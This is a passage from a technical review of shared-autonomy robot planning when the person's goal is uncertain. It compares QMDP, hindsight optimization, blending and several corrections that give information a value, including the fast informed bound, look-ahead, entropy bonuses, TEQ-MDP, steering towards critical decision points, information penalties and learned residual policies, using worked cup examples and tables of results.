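Fontaine and Nikolaidis also compared the controller with blending in a scene with one goal and one obstacle. Blending often hit the obstacle, even when the person steered almost perfectly. The person might go left around the obstacle while the robot went right, and the average of the two movements led straight into it. The hindsight-optimization controller had almost no collisions. In scenarios without a collision, it averaged 6.70 seconds, compared with 7.95 for blending.

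With only one possible goal, however, there is no uncertainty for QMDP to handle. In this test, the person's input served only as evidence about the goal, so the arm was effectively autonomous. The blending method always gave the robot 60% of the control and the person 40%. The result is therefore evidence against mixing two movements near an obstacle, but it isn't evidence for or against averaging over goals. The times are also not typical, because the search kept the slowest scenario in each cell.

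Bhatt and colleagues compared the hindsight-optimization controller with a version of blending in scenarios with two goals. Both controllers update their beliefs in the same way, but the blending controller lets the person steer alone until its belief in one goal passes a threshold, then takes over completely. Because the belief update is the same, the comparison is closer to a test of how the robot uses its belief. They ran the same search for slow scenarios on both controllers and, for each controller, added up the slowest time in each cell.

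| Controller | Time limit per scenario | Total time found | Highest possible total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hindsight optimization | 10 s | 21,400 s | 25,000 s | 86% |
| blending with a threshold | 20 s | 41,250 s | 50,000 s | 83% |

The highest possible total is the time limit multiplied by 2,500 cells, assuming both searches used the same cells. For both controllers, the search found scenarios in most cells that took close to the time limit. The small difference in the shares doesn't mean much because the limits were different. A 12-second scenario counts as the worst possible result under the first limit but not under the second. Neither controller seems clearly safer in the worst case, although QMDP was faster in the studies with people.

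### Failures when working side by side

Bhatt and colleagues also searched for failures in a task similar to gift-wrapping, in which a person labels three boxes and a robot stamps them. They then recreated four of the scenarios with a real robot arm and a person who copied the simulated movements.

In one of them, the person had finished box A and the robot had finished box C. The robot still had to stamp A and B, and B was closer. It should go to A if the person went to B next, and to B otherwise. The robot estimated that the person was more likely to go to A or C than to B, so it set off for B. The person was also going to B, and the robot detected this too late to avoid going all the way back to A.

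This looks like the early fork, where the robot acted as if it would learn the goal sooner than it did. But another possible cause is that the robot, as Bhatt and colleagues describe it, still counted A as one of the person's possible goals after the person had finished it. If the robot gave each box a probability of one third, it would calculate a two-thirds chance that B would be free. With A removed, as in Javdani and colleagues' version of the method, the chance would be only one half.

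Even an exact planner would sometimes head for the wrong box when the odds favoured that box. Measuring how much of the delay comes from QMDP would require running an exact planner on the same scenario with the same beliefs.

The other three scenarios depend less on the approximation:

- The robot reached a position near the limits of its joints and had to plan a new movement. It had never given a wrong goal a probability above 0.3.
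- The robot gave the wrong box a probability of 0.9, but this hardly affected the total time, because the box it went to was free anyway.
- The person worked on A and then B while the robot worked on B and then A, so both needed C at the end and one had to wait.

The last delay happened because the robot plans only as far as its next box. If it had stamped B, then C, then A, it would never have needed the same box as the person. It could have made the same mistake even if it had always known which box the person would choose next.

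Bhatt and colleagues also used the search to find arrangements in which the team worked especially fast. In one, the boxes were far enough apart for the robot to predict the person's goal well. It never gave a wrong box a probability above 0.4, and the team finished in 38 seconds. In another, the boxes were close together, and the robot once gave a wrong box a probability of 0.8. The team still finished in 31 seconds, because the robot could start moving towards all the boxes at once and quickly switch to a different one when the person started working.

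## Corrections that give information a value

In the cup example, the best action was to ask the person which cup was right, but QMDP waited forever. Several methods correct this, and most keep the known-goal values that make QMDP fast.

### A tighter bound that makes no difference here

The correction that stays closest to QMDP is the fast informed bound, which Hauskrecht introduced as a less optimistic estimate. Write s for the full state, including the hidden part, and o for an observation. QMDP computes

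Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · min_a′ Q(s′, a′)

The minimum is inside the sum over s′, so the robot chooses a separate next action for every state it might reach. The fast informed bound moves the minimum outwards:

F(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ_o min_a′ Σ_s′ P(s′, o | s, a) · F(s′, a′)

The robot must now choose one next action for each observation, although that choice can still depend on s, the state before the move. In effect, the robot learns the hidden state one step late and has to infer from the observation what has changed since. As in QMDP, it averages F(s, a) by belief and takes the action with the lowest average. Using one action for several states can't have a lower expected cost than using the best action for each, so F is never below Q. Hauskrecht proves that the resulting estimate is still never above the true optimal cost.

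For a robot that sees everything except a fixed goal, the two formulas are the same. The full state is s = (x, g), and the observation is the next situation x′. Since the goal can't change, the only state that fits both g and x′ is (x′, g). The inner sum therefore has a single term, and the formula becomes

F_g(x, a) = C_g(x, a) + Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a, g) · min_a′ F_g(x′, a′)

This is the definition of Q_g. If the goal has not changed, learning it one step late does no harm, so the fast informed bound also makes the robot wait.

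The fast informed bound does help if people change their minds. Suppose that in each step before the robot fetches a cup, the person switches to the other cup with probability 0.2, and that asking reveals their current choice. QMDP still gives waiting a score of 5. Under the fast informed bound, the robot will know only which cup the person wanted before the wait. Fetching that cup has an expected cost of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 14 = 6. The wait adds 1, so waiting scores 7, and the robot asks instead because asking scores 6.5. It would still wait if the probability of a switch were below 0.15.

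Hauskrecht tested the bound on a robot in a maze of 20 rooms, where the hidden state is the robot's location and moves go in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The bound was tighter than QMDP's and the robot collected more reward on average, though he warns that no theory guarantees the higher reward. By his formulas, one round of the calculation can take |A| · |O| times as long as a round of QMDP, where |A| is the number of actions and |O| the number of observations, which is 48 times as long for the maze's six actions and eight observations.

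He also suggests a middle way in which the planner sorts the states into groups and assumes that the robot will learn only which group contains the true state. For a fixed goal, this would be tighter than QMDP. A robot facing four cups on two shelves could plan as if it will learn the right shelf but not the right cup. However, the number of linear pieces in the value function can again grow with every round, a problem that QMDP avoids.

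### Looking further ahead

Another correction is to postpone the moment at which the robot expects to know the goal, as in the two-route example, by using the exact equation for the next few steps and QMDP after that. Let L_0(x, b) be the lowest QMDP score at belief b. Each extra level of look-ahead applies the Bellman equation over beliefs once more:

L_k(x, b) = min_a [ Σ_g b(g) · C_g(x, a) + Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, a, b) · L_(k−1)(x′, b′) ]

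Because b′ depends on what the robot observes, information now has a value during the first k steps. The table gives the scores in the cup example when both cups are equally likely.

| Extra levels | Fetch | Ask | Wait | Robot's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (QMDP) | 9 | 6.5 | 5 | wait |
| 1 | 9 | 6.5 | 6 | wait |
| 2 | 9 | 6.5 | 7 | ask |
| 3 | 9 | 6.5 | 7.5 | ask |

The first two levels each add 1 to the score of waiting, which is then higher than the score of asking. After three levels, all the scores are exact.

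The estimate rises with each level but never exceeds the true optimum, so a planner can also use it to decide when to stop searching. Hauskrecht describes planners that combine an optimistic bound with a pessimistic one and search further only where the two bounds don't determine the best action. Here, the plan of asking and then fetching the right cup has a cost of exactly 6.5. Once two levels show that waiting has a cost of at least 7, asking must be optimal and the search can end. In his maze experiment, even one step of look-ahead tended to improve on choosing directly by the QMDP score, though the direct choice was faster.

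The number of levels a robot needs depends on how short its steps are. Suppose waiting carries a penalty of 1 per second and the robot acts 50 times a second, as the arm controller does. Each wait then adds 0.02, and the robot needs 125 extra levels before asking is better than waiting. With three actions and three observations per step, those levels produce about 10^119 histories. If each step in the plan lasts half a second instead, five extra levels are enough, with about 59,000 histories. The robot can still move and replan 50 times a second, because only the steps in the plan have to be longer.

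### Branching only where observations matter

Online planners reduce the work further by simulating random futures and running more simulations for promising actions. When there are many possible observations, though, they spread their simulations over so many branches that they can't look far ahead. In *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) let the planner decide at each belief whether an observation is worth branching on.

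At every belief, their method compares two values. The closed-loop value assumes that the robot will use its next observation, and the open-loop value assumes that it will ignore it. Both allow the robot to use or ignore later observations as it sees fit. In costs, the planner ignores the next observation if

V_open ≤ V_closed + κ · |V_closed|

where κ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. In the cup example, the closed-loop value at an even belief is 6.5, for asking. The best plan that ignores the next observation is to wait and ask one step later, at 7.5, which is 15% more. With κ at 0.1, the planner branches on the person's answer. With κ at 0.2, it may put the question off for a step.

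The loss from ignoring observations grows at most in proportion to κ, but this bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a long horizon, it is 400 · κ times the largest cost of a single step. For a κ of 0.1, that is 40 times the largest step cost, more than most short tasks could cost in total. Laouar and colleagues also prove that the search converges to the true optimum if κ shrinks at a suitable rate as simulations accumulate.

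The planner was tested against others on three simulated problems with many observations: tracking a moving target, collecting valuable rocks, and tagging a fleeing target using a sensor with about 1.5 million possible readings. Each planner had between 100 and 1,000 simulations per decision. Over 1,000 trials, the new planner had the highest average reward on all three problems and searched deeper than the other planners that use observations. A planner that never used observations while planning beat the standard tree search on the rock problem because it could look much further ahead.

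This planner estimates the cost beyond the end of the search by simulating random actions. QMDP scores could replace those estimates wherever the known-goal problems are easy to solve, but the experiments did not include this.

This method could have difficulty with a joystick that the robot reads 50 times a second. Suppose pushes point to the cup the user wants 60% of the time and the robot's belief in the left cup is 0.77. One push to the right lowers the belief to 0.69, which doesn't change which cup the robot would fetch. Each push appears to have no value on its own, so the planner might ignore them all, even though four pushes to the right in a row would reverse the choice. Laouar and colleagues mention a related weakness, which is that the planner may keep choosing to ignore valuable information if its search doesn't reveal the value.

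### Paying the robot for information

A much cheaper correction is to keep the QMDP score and subtract a bonus for reducing uncertainty:

score(a) = Σ_g b(g) · Q_g(x, a) − λ · [ H(b) − E H(b′) ]

H is the entropy of the belief in bits, E H(b′) is the expected entropy after the next observation, and λ is the value the designer assigns to each bit of information. The extra computation is one step of belief updates for each action.

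When the two cups are equally likely, the answer to the question removes exactly one bit of uncertainty, so asking has a score of 6.5 − λ. The robot therefore asks instead of waiting when λ is above 1.5. The next table shows the results for other probabilities of the more likely cup.

| λ | Belief 0.5 | Belief 0.8 | Belief 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (QMDP) | wait | wait | fetch |
| 2 | ask | wait | fetch |
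| 4 | ask | ask | fetch |
| 8 | ask | ask | ask |
| best action | ask | fetch | fetch |

No value of λ gives the best action in all three columns. At a belief of 0.8, fetching scores 6 and waiting scores 5, and a bonus for asking changes neither score. The robot can therefore ask too much or wait too long, but it won't fetch the cup when it should. Looking ahead two levels would give the best action in all three columns, because it raises the score of waiting.

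At a belief of 0.95, only 0.29 bits of uncertainty are left, and asking costs 2 more than fetching. The robot asks anyway once λ is above about 7. A designer who sets λ high to prevent endless waiting may therefore get a robot that asks even when it is almost certain of the answer.

The bonus is also the same for every bit of information, however useful. If two cups stand side by side, learning which one the person wants helps the robot very little, but it gets the same bonus as learning which end of a long table to go to. In experiments by Laouar and colleagues, a planner that favoured observations with high entropy had the lowest reward on all three problems. They conclude that observation entropy is a poor substitute for the value of information, because an observation can be unpredictable without being relevant to the task.

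POMDP-lite, by Chen and colleagues, also adds a reward for exploration. Lee, Hou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* that such methods aim to act optimally eventually rather than from the start, with a probabilistic guarantee of getting close. Lee and colleagues warn that these methods can explore too much and end up in unsafe situations. An assistant that helps someone pick up one cup also has little time to benefit from exploring. Brooks and Szafir (2019) brought the idea of balancing information against progress to shared autonomy in *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy*.

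### Weighting information by uncertainty

A fixed bonus is often too small when the robot is lost or too large when it is nearly certain. Melo and Ribeiro (2005), in *The Use of Transition Entropy in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, make its influence depend on the belief. Their method, TEQ-MDP, solves the fully visible problem twice. One solution, Q, is the ordinary one. The other, Q_N, uses modified rewards that favour informative actions. The robot then takes the action with the highest value of

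Σ_s b(s) · [ H(b) · Q_N(s, a) + (1 − H(b)) · Q(s, a) ]

Here H(b) is the entropy, rescaled to run from 0 for certainty to 1 for complete uncertainty. The robot uses only Q when it is certain of the state and only Q_N when it is completely uncertain. To compute the modified rewards, Melo and Ribeiro take the best reward available one step later and reduce it according to how much uncertainty would remain after an observation.

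The robot does most of this work before the task starts, and that stage took up to about three times as long as it did with QMDP. During the task, the robot only needs to calculate the entropy and combine the two tables.

The two methods earned broadly similar rewards on six of nine test problems, but TEQ-MDP did far better on the other three. The largest problem was an office map with 89 states, where the robot had unreliable wall sensors and didn't know its location. TEQ-MDP reached the goal in 63.7% of runs and QMDP in 3.9%. The QMDP robot soon got stuck repeating its stand-still action, much as the robot in the cup example keeps waiting, while the TEQ-MDP robot kept turning to look around.

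In a guessing game, the robot has to name the card an opponent holds and may peek for free. TEQ-MDP scored 9.7 and QMDP 1.1, because QMDP named the same card every time without looking. When the cards are equally likely, the QMDP formula gives the same score to peeking, doing nothing and naming either card, so breaking ties in favour of peeking would have fixed QMDP here.

TEQ-MDP can also do worse than QMDP. In a task about inspecting and painting parts, with very little discounting of later rewards, it scored 11.9 and QMDP scored 13.4. Melo and Ribeiro attribute the differences on the first six problems to chance, but this one is about nine standard errors if the spreads they report are standard deviations over their 1,000 runs.

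The method also doesn't carry over directly to problems stated in costs. It makes an uninformative action less attractive by shrinking its reward towards zero. If rewards are negative, as when every second is penalized, shrinking them makes the action look better. A designer would first have to restate the task with positive rewards, such as a reward for reaching the goal, and the robot's choices could depend on the size of that reward.

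### Steering people towards revealing choices

When the person's actions are the observations, a robot can gather information by creating a situation in which people with different goals would act differently. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2026) calls these situations critical decision points. The person's next step then provides evidence about their goal, so they don't have to signal it on purpose, as in the block-building example.

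To find such situations, the robot adds up how much the predicted actions differ for each pair of goals:

M(x) = Σ_(g<h) D(π_g(x), π_h(x))

π_g(x) is the probability of each action by a person who wants g, and D measures the difference between two such distributions. The robot searches a few turns ahead for a plan with a low value of

λ₁ · (task cost) − λ₂ · M(x)

(The general algorithm in the paper prints a plus sign before the second term, which would steer the robot away from revealing situations if M is a measure of disagreement.)

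This would help with the cup in line with a bowl, where M is zero on the straight route and positive on the detour. QMDP scores the detour 1 second worse, so the robot takes it once λ₂ · M is above 1. The result depends on the weight, as it does with an entropy bonus. M also counts all pairs of goals equally, even those the robot has almost ruled out.

In Ghose and colleagues' main experiment, a simulated person and robot take turns preparing one of 30 meals, such as a smoothie or a stew. Only the person knows which one. The recipes share many steps, so fetching a spoon reveals little about the meal, whereas adding kale to a bowl instead of a pan distinguishes a salad from a stew.

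In this version, the robot looks for actions that fit many recipes and are likely to change its belief substantially. These two goals support each other because, when the robot does the steps that the recipes share, the person has only the more specific steps left and has to reveal which meal they are making. The planner searches four turns ahead and considers only the five most likely actions at each turn. A neural network trained on 300,000 action sequences provides the belief.

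Without any mistakes, a meal took 18.7 steps on average. The table shows how many unnecessary steps each method added.

| Method | Extra steps |
| --- | --- |
| steering towards critical decision points | 0.70 |
| maximizing information gain | 7.02 |
| critical decision points without the history of actions | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 |

Bayesian Delegation updates its belief from the person's actions but isn't designed to influence them. The method that maximizes information gain also rewards useful actions, but it tended to commit to specific ingredients too early, and in a demonstration with a real robot it fetched an onion for a smoothie.

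The experiment has no QMDP robot, but one might also use up the shared steps and leave the revealing ones to the person. An action that fits many recipes is a hedge, and QMDP favours hedges while placing no value on information. When Ghose and colleagues removed the term for changes in belief and kept only the preference for general actions, the robot still predicted the meal fairly well but took more unnecessary steps. This suggests that hedging alone isn't enough, but their measure of generality counts how many recipes use an action and ignores how serious a mistake would be.

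They also tested the method in a game of hide-and-seek, in which the seeker tries to make the hider reveal a secret route. In four simulated buildings, the seeker caught the hider sooner with this method than by exploring at random or simply chasing. With real robots, the method took 27 time steps on average, while random exploration took 39 more and chasing took 24 more.

None of these results show whether people mind being steered, a concern that partly led Javdani and colleagues to avoid explicit information gathering. The main experiments used simulated people, and a researcher played the human in the tests with real robots. Steering also wastes unusually little effort in the cooking task, because fetching water early helps with many meals. Ghose and colleagues also assume that people make no mistakes and never change their goal.

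### Charging for foresight

Bonuses for learning leave QMDP's unrealistic assumption in place. An alternative is to let the plan for each goal use knowledge of that goal, but penalize it for the advantage this gives. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) developed a general theory of such penalties in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*.

In the cup example, the charge for fetching a cup is the expected cost of fetching it under the robot's actual belief, minus the actual cost. If the cups are equally likely, the expected cost is 9. Fetching the right cup, as a plan made with knowledge of the goal would do, has a cost of 4 and a charge of 5. Fetching the wrong cup has a cost of 14 and a charge of −5. Both total 9, so knowing the goal in advance no longer gives a plan an advantage.

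If the robot asks first, its actual belief becomes certain, so the expected cost of fetching the right cup is 4 and there is no charge. The scores now match the exact costs:

| First action | QMDP score | Score with the charge | Exact cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fetch a cup | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| ask | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| wait | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Waiting scores 7.5 because it leaves the robot's belief evenly split. The robot would then incur a penalty for fetching the right cup immediately, so its best next action is to ask.

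In general, the charge needs an estimate W(x, b) of the remaining cost at each belief. After action a leads to situation x′ and belief b′, the charge is

E[ C_h(x, a) + W(x″, b″) ] − [ C_g(x, a) + W(x′, b′) ]

The expectation is over the goals h and next situations x″ that the robot considers possible at belief b, and the second bracket corresponds to what actually happened. The charges average to zero for a policy that doesn't use the goal, so they don't change its expected total cost. With the charges included, a plan that may use the goal can do at least as well as that policy, so the average over such plans is an optimistic bound for any W. The bound is exact if W is the true optimal cost.

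The values QMDP has already computed can supply a good W. In the early-fork example, let W be the average of the known-goal values, Σ_g b(g) · V_g(x). A hand that enters the correct narrow branch before the robot has learned the goal takes 7 steps. When the goal becomes known after step 4, the remaining cost is 3, while a robot with an even belief would have expected 3 or 9 with equal probability, an average of 6. The charge is the difference of 3, so the early fork scores 10 and the robot takes the middle route, which scores 8. With W set to zero, there would be no charge in this example, because every step costs 1 under both goals and the advantage only appears later.

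The information penalty depends on the belief that an uninformed robot would hold, so the robot has to plan for each goal using that belief as well as the situation. A controller could sample futures and solve each one with the penalties included, as in hindsight optimization, but these problems are harder than ordinary known-goal planning, and the robot would have to solve them again at every decision.

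### Learning the correction

Lee and colleagues move the hard computation into training. They start with a set of experts, each of which knows how to act for one possible hidden state. A fixed rule combines their advice into a recommended action, and a neural network adds a correction:

a = a_expert + a_correction

The network takes the situation, the belief and the recommendation as input. It trains in simulation, where each episode has a randomly drawn hidden state and the network gets only the observations a real robot would. An action that lowers the immediate reward but leads to useful information raises the episode's total reward, so the network can learn to take it without a separate bonus.

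For instance, as the robot heads toward the cup and the bowl, the experts would recommend going straight ahead for both. The network could learn to add a sideways movement when the belief is evenly split, so that the person's pushes reveal the goal in time. Once the belief is certain, the experts' advice is already right and the correction can be close to zero. Adding a correction to the advice works for movements like these, but a question can't be added to a velocity, so asking would need a separate output.

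Lee and colleagues combine the experts by following the one for the most likely state or by taking a weighted average of their actions. QMDP averages costs instead. Averaging actions has the same trouble with obstacles as blending. Lee and colleagues require a combining rule that stays fixed during training, responds quickly, and follows the right expert when the belief is certain. QMDP can meet all three requirements, so it could be used instead. In their experience, speed often matters more than the quality of the initial advice.

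An idealised version of the learning algorithm provably improves steadily on the starting policy and ends at a local optimum. That policy is better than its neighbours, but it could still be one that never asks a useful question. The starting policy is close to the experts' advice only if the initial corrections are small.

Lee and colleagues' experiments include a robot that moves through a crowd of pedestrians with hidden goals and an arm that reaches for a can using noisy sensors. They report that the correction improved on the experts in every task and did much better than learning methods without experts.

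Training for shared autonomy would need a realistic simulation of how a person steers. If simulated people always steer promptly, the network may learn to wait for input that a real person never gives. A new kind of task or a different set of goals could also require more training, whereas QMDP needs only a value function for each new goal.
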